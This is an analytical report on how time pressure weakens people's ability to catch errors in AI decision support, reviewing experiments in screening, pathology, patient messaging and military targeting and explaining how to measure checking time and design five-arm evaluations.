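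Their test also compares only how much damage the wrong advice did at each speed, which is narrower than what a service would want to know. Accuracy on these pairs, averaged over first and final answers, fell significantly as the viewing time shrank. People who had seen the faces only briefly were more often wrong before they saw the system's advice, and then had no correct answer to keep. Together, these results mean that people caught fewer of the system's errors at two seconds than at ten. It makes no difference to border security whether an officer dropped the right answer because of the system's advice or had already made the same mistake. The catch rate includes both, so it can fall as viewing time shrinks even when the advice becomes no more persuasive.

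Accuracy also falls in longer tasks. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle was best for each mission. With 12 seconds for each decision instead of 25, people used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), summarizing this experiment in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that people detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had less time. People used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent.

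Most participants in these studies were not professionals at the task. But *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate before some genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative result. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model, about half of which were highly accurate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

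Without the AI, the average estimate was off by 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 points under the countdown. With the AI, it was off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. The AI improved the estimates at both speeds. The countdown also appeared to increase the error less with the AI, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues used the threshold of 25% tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted the cases in which a participant first placed a sample on the correct side of the threshold, then moved it to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (about 7%), including 19 of the 280 made with the countdown and 19 of the 280 made without it.

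The identical counts are weak evidence that haste does no harm. With so few cases, the true rate under the countdown could plausibly be about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it, which is more than half of the whole effect. The 7% is also a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of AI errors that the pathologists caught.

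Some of these cases may not be due to the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one week might well estimate 27% two weeks later even without AI. No control group did both rounds unaided, so it is unclear how often this happens.

The mistakes did seem to be bigger under time pressure. The final estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points in the 19 cases with a countdown and 19.4 points in the 19 cases without one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, although not more frequent. However, the estimates varied so much that this difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily have arisen by chance.

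The evidence on reliance in general is firmer, because it uses nearly all the estimates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), an extended analysis of the same experiment, modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight on the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of how far participants moved towards the AI also rose significantly. More experienced participants moved less.

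Participants followed the AI across the threshold for the DNA test 67 times. This corrected their decision in 29 cases and made it wrong in 38. The AI still made their percentages more accurate on average at both speeds, so a hospital that measured only the average error would have judged the system a success.

### When the advice comes and which part of the decision is cut short

People saw the aid's advice before the image in the 2021 luggage task, but gave their own answer first in the face-matching task. The order might matter more when people are hurried, because of what psychologists call anchoring. Someone who starts from the AI's answer needs time to move away from it, and may run out before moving far enough.

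In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders directly. Participants played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens. For each alien, they saw its symptoms and a set of logical rules, from which they could work out the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. The inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's accuracy was 70%.

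In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one clock counting down the session and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, which they could exceed. Overreliance here means the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant adopted.

| | No AI | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without time pressure | 66% | 77% | 79% |
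| Accuracy under time pressure | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Overreliance without time pressure | – | 41% | 36% |
| Overreliance under time pressure | – | 59% | 44% |
| Seconds per alien without time pressure | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien under time pressure | 44 | 41 | 55 |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. Overreliance rose much less when people had to answer before seeing the advice, yet accuracy fell by the same three percentage points in both groups. This was partly because adopting an inferior medicine still earned half a point. Also, hurried people who worked without the AI scored only 51%, so many of those who adopted bad advice would probably have been wrong anyway. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no effect of time pressure and missed the large rise in overreliance.

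Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first is better under time pressure, because accuracy is similar and people finish faster. At 41 seconds instead of 55, a person gets through about a third more cases. That is a good argument when all errors are about equally serious, but when accepting an AI error can kill a patient, the 15-point difference in overreliance may justify the extra 14 seconds.

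The better order may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they adopted faulty advice, a tendency that stayed fairly stable throughout the session. Among hurried people in the half that adopted it more often, accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well with either order. This analysis was exploratory, and it used a group whose kind of assistance varied from puzzle to puzzle.

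Two earlier luggage-screening experiments, which gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray, also suggest that the order of advice and inspection matters. Having less time lowered performance with or without the aid when the advice came before people inspected the image, but only without the aid when the advice came afterwards. Having less time did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Only the experiment in which the advice came first shows that time pressure harms decisions with or without support, the finding for which Salatino and colleagues cite this work.

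Cao and colleagues (2023), whose findings Swaroop and colleagues summarise, studied decisions in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice and can then revise their answer. Giving people less time to study the case before their first answer did not consistently make them rely on the AI more, but giving them less time to reconsider after seeing its advice usually made them rely on it less. A likely explanation is that people keep their first answer when they have no time to weigh a different one. The results also depended on the type of task.

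This helps reconcile some of the other findings. Hua and colleagues shortened only the first look and let people reconsider for as long as they wanted, and reliance rose. A hospital that asks doctors to record their own opinion first and then gives them three seconds to respond to the AI might see reliance fall. The doctors would be less likely to give up correct opinions, but they would also keep more of their wrong ones. If the AI is much more accurate than the doctors, the joint error rate would probably rise because of false overrides rather than overreliance.

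When the advice comes first, the decision has only one phase to shorten, and more time seems to help people move away from the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with the help of an AI. People with less time were less able to adjust away from its suggestion, while those who knew something about the subject were better able to. But order can't explain all the results, because the luggage screeners in the 2021 study also saw the advice first, and being rushed did not make them depend on it more.

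### Time limits, felt pressure and high stakes

Experimenters have hurried people in different ways. Hua and colleagues took the faces away but let people think as long as they liked. Swaroop and colleagues showed a clock that people could ignore. Rieger and colleagues cut the search off and told participants that a missing answer counted as "no threat". In their study, haste raised the share of missed weapons by 9.4 percentage points and the share of false alarms by only 4.0. Some of the extra misses may come from unfinished searches. In a real security lane, the bag would stop on the belt until the screener decided, so the same shortage of time would lengthen the queue.

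Real deadlines mostly apply to a batch of cases. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their ten-second countdown for each case differs from practice, where pathologists feel time pressure from the number of samples waiting. Someone with 200 cases and an afternoon can hurry through the easy ones and save time for the hard ones, which a fixed limit per case prevents. But they may also misjudge which cases are hard, or fall behind early and rush everything at the end. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a limit on the whole task harmed performance more than a limit on each trial. Rieger and Manzey applied time pressure trial by trial in one of their medical search experiments and block by block in the other, and got the same pattern of results. It remains unclear which form is worse, so a test that times each case may overstate or understate the effect of real deadlines.

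Time pressure also affects how people work after it is removed. Before their main experiment, Swaroop and colleagues ran one in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers then noticed that people kept working fast in untimed blocks after a timed one. In the main experiment, where each person worked in only one condition, the figures were 41% and 59%. The students who kept complying with their 95% reliable aid in the second session showed a similar carry-over. Experiments in which the same people work at both speeds may therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure. Similarly, staff who learn to check quickly during a busy winter may not slow down in spring.

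A time limit also differs from the feeling of being short of time, and confusing the two can exaggerate the limit's effect. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 85 final-year medical students, 16 physicians and 8 nurses to answer 16 clinical questions from their own knowledge. The participants then answered the same questions using a search engine for medical literature, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes for each search. When they said afterwards that they had not had enough time, 41.0% of their answers were right, compared with 64.7% when they said they had had more than enough. They also changed more right answers into wrong ones under high pressure.

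These percentages compare answers grouped by how much time pressure people felt, not by the three time limits, which the researchers assigned at random. Someone who can't find the answer to a hard question is likely to feel short of time, so the difficulty of the question could cause both the feeling and the wrong answer. The first round, which had no enforced limit, provides slight evidence of this. People correctly answered 30.7% of the questions on which they later felt hurried, compared with 36.1% of the others. The gap after searching is much larger, so lack of time probably did play a part, but the study can't show how much. The tool also gave people documents to read rather than a recommendation to accept or reject.

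High stakes differ from a deadline because they give people a reason to use the time they have for checking, rather than reducing that time. A doctor who knows that a mistake could kill a patient may read an AI's draft more carefully, or may follow its advice for fear of being blamed for ignoring it. Doctors in an emergency department face both pressures, but researchers can't separate their effects if a test adds a countdown and a large reward together. Swaroop and colleagues offered the same three-dollar bonus to the best performer in each condition, so the financial incentive was the same with and without time pressure.

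Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack, with either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision and with or without an AI's recommendation. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified and in 2% of those where it clearly was not. In scenarios that set a military gain against harm to civilians or infrastructure, they attacked 60% of the time. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of time or of the AI on these decisions.

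Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when they had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of time as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance. That goes beyond their data, because they do not report how often the AI was right or how often participants followed it when it was wrong. A person can feel less responsible for a decision and still make it well. The experiment also shows little about how real stakes would change the way people check the AI's advice, because no lives depended on the participants' answers.

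### What can be predicted for a new system

People's own judgement will probably get worse when they have much less time than the task needs. This happened with faces, X-rays, simulated medical images and logic puzzles, and the pathologists' estimates suggest the same. A good aid will probably make up for a large part of the loss. In the face-matching task, time pressure lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points before they saw the advice and two after it. In the alien task, it lowered accuracy by 15 points without the AI and three with it.

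A highly accurate AI will probably still do better alone than with a hurried person overruling it, as it did in the face-matching and medical search tasks. The drone results that Tunstall and Rice summarise are the exception. People did better than the alien-task AI at both speeds, but that AI scored only 70%, and they could check its reasoning on the screen. The prediction therefore needs to account for both the AI's accuracy and the accuracy of its users at their working speed.

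It is less certain that people will rely on the AI more when they are in a hurry. They probably will if the AI is clearly better than they are, they see its advice before forming their own judgment, and time is very short. They may not if the AI is mediocre or the deadline is mild, and they may rely on it less if they have too little time to reconsider.

The catch rate is the hardest quantity to predict. It probably falls under time pressure, but by an amount that varies too much between tasks to generalize. In the alien task with the advice first, the share of faulty recommendations that people rejected dropped from 59% to 41%, while the pathologists showed no visible change in how often the AI led them astray. The effect is also hard to study with an accurate AI, because it makes so few errors. The luggage aid missed one weapon in each block of 60 images, and the face-matching system made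 two errors in every 26 pairs. "No significant effect" in such experiments often means that there were too few errors to detect one. A test of a new system needs enough planted errors to detect a change, and a sample size calculation can determine how many.

Average accuracy can barely change even when haste makes people miss more of an AI's errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases. With more time, people catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct answers. In a hurry, they catch 40% and wrongly override 2%. Haste then raises missed AI errors from 2% to 3% of all decisions and lowers false overrides from 2.85% to 1.9%. The total error rate only rises from 4.85% to 4.9%, but 50% more AI errors get through. If the missed errors are emergencies and the false overrides lead to unnecessary blood tests, haste leaves patients worse off.

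The organisation therefore has to measure the catch rate and the false override rate separately, at the speed its own staff work, with the AI's advice appearing when it will in service. The published experiments can't supply these numbers, since most tested students or members of the public on tasks that take seconds. None varied the time a doctor has to check an AI-written reply to a patient, so they can't show how many of the errors in Biro and colleagues' drafts a doctor would miss on an evening with a backlog.

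## How to measure the time people will have for each decision

To test AI decision support at working speed, an evaluator first has to measure that speed. Many organisations know only how many cases a team closes in a day and how many hours it works. Dividing the hours by the cases gives an average time per case, but people have less time than that when cases pile up. The software's logs allow a much better estimate, but the evaluator has to make several choices in using them, and a wrong choice can change the result a lot.

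### From the log to the checking time

The evaluator first defines one decision, with a start and an end that the software records. For a drafted reply to a patient, the decision could start when the doctor opens the message and end when she sends the answer. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital in this way. They divided the time for each reply into reading time, from the last opening of the message to the start of the reply, and drafting time, from then until sending.

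| Median time | Started from a blank reply | Kept at least a tenth of the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 34 s | 53 s |
| Drafting | 88 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s |

(The medians of the two parts don't add up to the median of the total, which is normal for medians.)

The total times are almost equal, but clinicians who used the draft spent 19 seconds longer reading before they started to reply, and they probably did some of their checking during that reading. Timing only the editing would have missed this checking, while using the total time would have counted reading the patient's message as checking. The 19-second difference is only a rough guide, because clinicians chose when to use the draft.

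If the definition of checking time is too narrow, the measured times will be too short. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies based on such logs. They note that record vendors' time-in-inbox figures cover only the inbox screens, although answering a message often means looking elsewhere in the record. Some researchers therefore count all the time between opening a message and answering it. A very short checking time suggests that the definition is too narrow when the log shows that the doctor also opened the patient's test results. Measuring from the last time the message was opened can also make checking times too short, because a doctor who reads a message carefully, puts it aside and answers it after lunch will seem to have decided in seconds.

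The next step is to extract the timestamps. Certified electronic health records in the United States must keep an audit log of who viewed, edited or printed each part of a record. Other software may record only the final decision, so the buyer should ask the supplier to log when the AI output appeared, which documents the user opened, what they decided and whether they changed the output. Logs also contain events generated by the system, such as a server's response to a request. Counting these as human activity makes it look as if someone is using an idle screen, and the mistake often shows up as steady activity at hours when nobody was on duty.

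The evaluator then has to separate active checking from time when a case is just left open. The usual method treats any gap between clicks or keystrokes longer than a set limit as a break. Rule and colleagues found limits ranging from five seconds, used by the record vendor Epic, to five minutes. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* used the five-minute limit. If a doctor reads a long note for 40 seconds without clicking or typing, the five-second limit excludes that time. The five-minute limit includes it, but would also count a four-minute phone call as checking.

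A limit that is too strict makes long documents seem to take almost no time to read, while one that is too loose produces long checking times that cluster around meetings and meal breaks. Calculating the results with two or three limits shows how far the median moves. A figure from a supplier's dashboard is hard to use without knowing the rule used to calculate it. Of the 58 studies in the review that measured active time, only 34 explained how they had defined it.

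Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues instead left out messages with more than ten minutes of reading or more than six minutes of drafting, about 4% of messages in each case. Most of these delays were probably interruptions, but some may have been hard cases that a clinician checked carefully. Removing them barely changes the median but can lower the mean and the upper percentiles considerably. The evaluator shouldn't remove very short times in the same way, because a two-second approval, unless it is a recording error, is the kind of decision that a test at working speed is meant to study.

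No rule for interpreting gaps in the logs can show whether a person was reading the screen or looking away, so someone has to watch a sample of people work. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* calls such observation the gold standard for checking what the logs mean. Only eight of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed reported any validation of their measures.

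The observer notes when the person starts and stops checking, what she looks at, and anything she does outside the software, such as asking a colleague. The evaluator then compares these times with the log for the same cases. Observers also miss things. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that observers followed 101 patient visits but recorded the physician's log-in and log-off times in only about three quarters of them, while the log captured every time point the researchers needed. People may also check more carefully when someone is watching, and comparing their logs from watched and unwatched shifts gives a rough idea of the size of this effect.

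Evaluators need to know the workload to interpret checking times. For each hour, they should record how many cases arrived, how many were finished, how many were still waiting, how many reviewers were on duty and how often the reviewers were interrupted. Evaluators often make the mistake of measuring demand by the number of finished cases. When reviewers are already working at their limit, that number stays flat while the backlog grows, so the worst hour of the day can look ordinary.

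Measuring only during office hours also misses the work people do at other times. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite research in which clinicians spent about 50 minutes a day on their inboxes, 37% of it outside working hours. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, observers followed physicians during their shifts, and the researchers then used logs to find out how long each physician kept working on the records in the next 48 hours, or until the next shift.

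Finally, the evaluator should report percentiles as well as the mean. In the Dutch hospital, the median reply that used the draft took 153 seconds in total, but a quarter of such replies took less than 85 seconds and another quarter took more than 254. The 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles describe the spread well enough for most purposes. Calculating them for each reviewer also helps, because a team that averages 20 seconds may consist of people who all take about 20 seconds, or of some who take five and others who take 35.

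### Why the same average can catch fewer errors

The earlier calculation for Model B showed that an average checking time can hide errors. To see how this works over a whole day, suppose the catch rate follows this invented curve, where t is the checking time in seconds:

d(t) = 0.9 × (1 − exp(−t/15))

It levels off at 90%. Suppose 1,000 cases contain 50 AI errors, and reviewers have 20,000 seconds in total. They can spend 20 seconds on each case, or 35 seconds on each of the 500 cases that come in the quiet part of the day and five seconds on each of the 500 that come in the rush.

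| | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s on every case | 66% | 33 of 50 |
| 5 s on the rushed half | 26% | 6 of 25 |
| 35 s on the quiet half | 81% | 20 of 25 |
| Uneven day as a whole | 53% | 27 of 50 |

Reviewers average 20 seconds per case both times, but on the uneven day they miss 23 of the 50 errors instead of 17. Losing 15 seconds lowers the catch rate on a rushed case by 41 percentage points, while gaining 15 seconds raises it on a quiet case by only 15 points. The loss grows if the AI makes more of its errors during the rush, for instance because sicker patients come in then. If 35 of the 50 errors fell in the rushed half, reviewers would miss 29.

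An average taken by the hour hides even more. Suppose reviewers work for four hours at five seconds per case and four hours at 35 seconds. The average of the hourly figures is again 20 seconds. But reviewers get through seven times as many cases in a rushed hour as in a quiet one, so seven cases in eight get five seconds. The average per case is under nine seconds, and the catch rate is 32%. An evaluator can find this mistake by multiplying the reported average by the number of cases. If the result is far more than the hours people worked, the reported figure is an average over hours instead of cases.

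An uneven pace can catch more errors than a steady one when the average time is too short to review every case well. On the curve used earlier for Model B, reviewers need five seconds before they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. If they average only ten seconds per case, they catch 10% of the errors at a steady pace, but about 15% if they spend five seconds on half the cases and 15 seconds on the other half.

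### How short the time is in real workplaces

Published figures for time per decision are scarce, and the best known ones do not measure checking time. Hua and colleagues cite reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. These are targets, not records of what officers do, and they cover the whole encounter, including handling the document and asking questions, so the officer can spend only part of that time comparing the face with the photograph. The targets still give an upper limit on checking time, which most workplaces have not published.

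Military staff now use AI to help select targets, and the reported changes there are much larger. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote that AI tools can turn processes that took hours and sometimes days into seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The report also describes the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence and helps staff choose and assign targets. Using it, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

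Cooper's statement is a commander's public claim about whole processes, most of which consist of collecting and passing on information. The comparison of staff numbers comes from an earlier analysis by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Neither gives the number of seconds an officer has to check one proposed target. A hundredfold cut in staff could leave each person with far less time per target, or about the same amount if the software has taken over the clerical work.

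The CSET report's proposal for planning air missions shows how much the two times can differ. Assigning aircraft and crews to targets, one step in the process, now takes 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce that plan in minutes, but they allow a few hours for people to review and revise it. Both figures are projections for a system that doesn't exist yet. If commanders made minutes their new target for the whole step, they would leave no time for review.

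The shortest figure for time per decision comes from health insurance. In March 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had a system, PxDx, that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. According to the Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

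The average is misleading even if it is accurate. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". That averages a fifth of a second per claim, but a doctor who approves a batch with one click spends ten seconds on the batch and doesn't look at any individual claim. In a log, this appears as dozens of decisions with nearly or exactly the same timestamp. The evaluator should record them as a single batch and enter zero checking time for every case that nobody opened.

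Cigna disputes the account. According to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told InsuranceNewsNet that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna also said the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop patients from getting care. The case is therefore better evidence about how fast people approve a computer's output in bulk than about modern AI.

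The courts have not settled the facts either. Patients sued in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed some of their claims at the end of March 2025 and let others go ahead. A ruling at that stage mainly decides whether the allegations would be unlawful if true, so it didn't establish how long the doctors spent on each insurance claim. According to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two.

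Later that month the two sides were still questioning witnesses. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to extend the plaintiffs' deadline for requesting class-action status to 29 October 2026. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over the same process is under way in Connecticut. A later section discusses how much weight the law gives to review time.

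The Dutch hospital's figure of about two and a half minutes per message is the most reliable of these because it comes from logs of individual replies, although it covers only one hospital in 2024. The other figures give an organisation reason to measure how long its own people have for each decision, but they should not replace that measurement.

### Forecasting the tempo after launch

A measurement made before launch describes a service that is about to change. AI does not always shorten the work, though forecasts often assume it will. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using about 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural US health system. They trained models on about 144,000 of the pairs and drew their test cases from the rest. A language model then compared each AI draft with a clinician's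 reply and counted what the clinician would have had to add or delete to turn the draft into that reply.

By this measure, the best AI drafts would save clinicians about a quarter of the editing. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would save about as much. So a lot of the editing comes from differences in clinicians' judgement and style, and even a draft without errors could need heavy changes. The unadapted models also tended to write longer drafts and rarely asked patients follow-up questions.

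Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. The study behind this warning makes it plausible but doesn't show it, because nobody timed the clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) notes this gap, and the Dartmouth team plans to measure editing time next. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on short messages. He thinks editing three quarters of a draft may take longer than writing from scratch.

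The Dutch logs, which do measure time, show almost no difference. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and drafts from newer models may need less editing. Even so, a cautious forecast for patient messages would start from no time saving and treat the supplier's promised saving as one scenario.

Managers decide what happens to any time the AI saves. They can let reviewers check more carefully, or raise the daily target, cut staff or accept more cases. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to further reduce people and time among the risks of military decision support. They warn that a capable system may lead commanders to underestimate how long human judgement takes, and that officers may cross-check less because they think the software has already done it.

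The business case for buying the system is often the best guide to how much time people will have. If the plan is to save 40% of staff hours on the same caseload, the average time per case must fall to 60% of today's. The evaluator should compare such planned savings with the logs. Burdick suggests that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day, but Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite research that put total inbox time at 50 minutes. A clinician with an unusually full inbox might save an hour or two, but a hospital couldn't plan on that for everyone.

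An invented example shows how the changes combine. Five reviewers, who each review for six hours a day, now handle 900 cases a day, which gives them 120 seconds per case. Opening and filing a case takes 15 seconds, leaving 105 for the decision. After launch, managers plan to keep four reviewers and raise the target to 1,500 cases a day, and they expect easier access to bring in another 300. The four reviewers will then have 48 seconds per case, with 33 for the decision. Total time per case falls by 60%, but time for the decision falls by more than two thirds because opening and filing still take 15 seconds.

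On the busiest days the service receives 50% more cases, or 2,700. If it has to clear them the same day, the capacity constraint described earlier leaves reviewers 32 seconds per case, including 17 for checking. If cases can wait until the next day, the extra work is spread out and the pace changes less, so the forecast also depends on the deadline.

Since these inputs are uncertain, the evaluator should calculate a low, a middle and a high case. Data from a pilot can narrow the range, but conditions in a pilot tend to be more favorable than in normal use. The Dutch clinicians had all completed a training course before they got access to the drafts, and people in a pilot often don't have to meet the new targets yet. Repeating the measurement a few weeks after launch, when the targets apply, will show whether the forecast was right.

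### Choosing the test speeds

Three speeds are enough for most tests. The main one is the expected median checking time after launch. In the invented service, the forecast mean on an ordinary day is 33 seconds, but a few long checks usually pull the mean above the median. If the median in today's logs is 80% of the mean, applying that ratio to the forecast gives a test speed of about 26 seconds per check.

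The second speed is for the tenth of cases handled at the busiest times. The evaluator ranks the hours or days in the log by the number of cases waiting and arriving per reviewer, then takes the busiest ones until they contain a tenth of all cases. The test speed is the median checking time of those cases, adjusted for expected changes in volume and staff. If the service's busiest days account for a tenth of its cases, this comes to about 14 seconds. The fastest tenth of cases would be the wrong choice, because many of them are fast only because they are easy. A test at their speed would force people to rush hard cases that they would slow down for even on a busy day.

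The third speed is an unhurried reference, where people have enough time that more would make no difference. It shows which errors people would miss however long they had. How much time is enough depends on the task. In one face-matching experiment that Hua and colleagues cite, people were right about 60% of the time after seeing the faces for a fifth of a second. They were right nearly 90% of the time after two seconds and did no better without a limit. In other experiments with faces, people did worse with two seconds than with ten or 30. Evaluators can avoid guessing how much time is enough by letting people take as long as they like and recording how long they take.

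On the curve from the uneven day, reviewers at the invented service would catch 90% of the AI's errors with no time pressure, 74% at 26 seconds and 55% at 14 seconds. A test at today's 105 seconds would also have given 90%, and the organisation would have launched expecting a catch rate that its reviewers could no longer reach. If a real test finds nearly the same catch rate at all three speeds, the forecast doesn't need to be precise. But if the rate drops sharply between the median and the busiest tenth, even a small mistake about volume or staffing could make the measured joint error rate wrong.

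## How to choose the comparisons and the test cases

An evaluator who has chosen the test speeds still has to decide whom to compare at those speeds and which cases to give them.

### The five arms of a complete test

A complete test has five arms, or sets of decisions made under the same conditions: people alone at working tempo, people alone with ample time, people with the AI at working tempo, people with the AI with ample time, and the AI alone. The AI working alone needs only one arm because time pressure doesn't affect its output. All five arms should use the same cases, or cases of equal difficulty.

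Suppose a test gives these error rates (the numbers are invented):

| | Working tempo | Ample time |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 12% | 7% |
| People with the AI | 6% | 4% |
| AI alone | 5% | 5% |

At working speed, the AI cuts people's error rate from 12% to 6%. But the AI alone has an error rate of 5%, so hurried reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. With ample time, reviewers bring the rate down to 4%, so adding human review to the AI reduces errors only if the service can slow down. Hurrying raises people's error rate by five percentage points without the AI and by two with it, so the AI makes up for part of the lost time.

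If staff now work without AI and with ample time, and managers plan to use the AI to speed them up, the error rate will fall from 7% to 6%, a much smaller improvement than the comparison at equal speed suggests. The organisation needs the comparison at equal speed to measure what the AI contributes, and the comparison with current practice to see what will change for patients.

Without the AI-alone arm, the evaluator would miss the harm that review does at working tempo. This arm takes little work, since the evaluator only has to run the software on the test cases. The evaluator also needs an arm with people working alone at the same tempo to tell whether the AI helps or hinders them. Biro and colleagues' study of drafted replies lacked this comparison. An unhurried arm with the AI is needed to learn whether hiring more reviewers would help. It probably wouldn't if reviewers still had a 6%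 error rate with ample time. If the budget is small, the easiest arm to drop is people working alone with ample time, unless that is how the service works today.

### Two standards of success

One standard is that people with the AI must make fewer errors than the AI alone. This is the right standard when the organisation could lawfully and safely let the AI act by itself, because human review then has to justify the time and money it takes. If people alone make fewer errors than the AI, people with the AI should also make fewer errors than people alone, since the organisation could do without the software.

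The other standard is that people with the AI must do no worse than people without it. This is the right standard when a person has to make the decision anyway, for example because the law requires a doctor to sign a prescription. The organisation is then choosing only between a doctor with the AI and a doctor without it.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define "synergy" as a combination of people and AI doing better than both people alone and the AI alone, and "augmentation" as the combination doing better than people alone. They consider augmentation an appropriate measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that keeping people involved can make sense even when an AI is more accurate on average, if those people prevent rare but very serious errors.

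A small test can seem to meet the second standard because it will often show no significant difference even when the AI does harm. The evaluator should decide before the test how large an increase in errors would be acceptable, and accept the system only if the confidence interval rules out a larger increase.

### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues also provide the broadest evidence on both standards. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, describing 106 experiments and yielding 370 effect sizes, each comparing a human-AI combination with a baseline. The researchers put very different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

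On average, the combinations failed the first standard. They did worse than the better of person or AI, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a small effect by convention. They met the second standard by doing better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, which is medium to large.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better if they had followed the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that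 people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did slightly better (g = 0.19). The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not, and only 34 of the effect sizes came from those tasks. Drafting a reply to a patient resembles a creation task, so the overall average may be a poor guide to it. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

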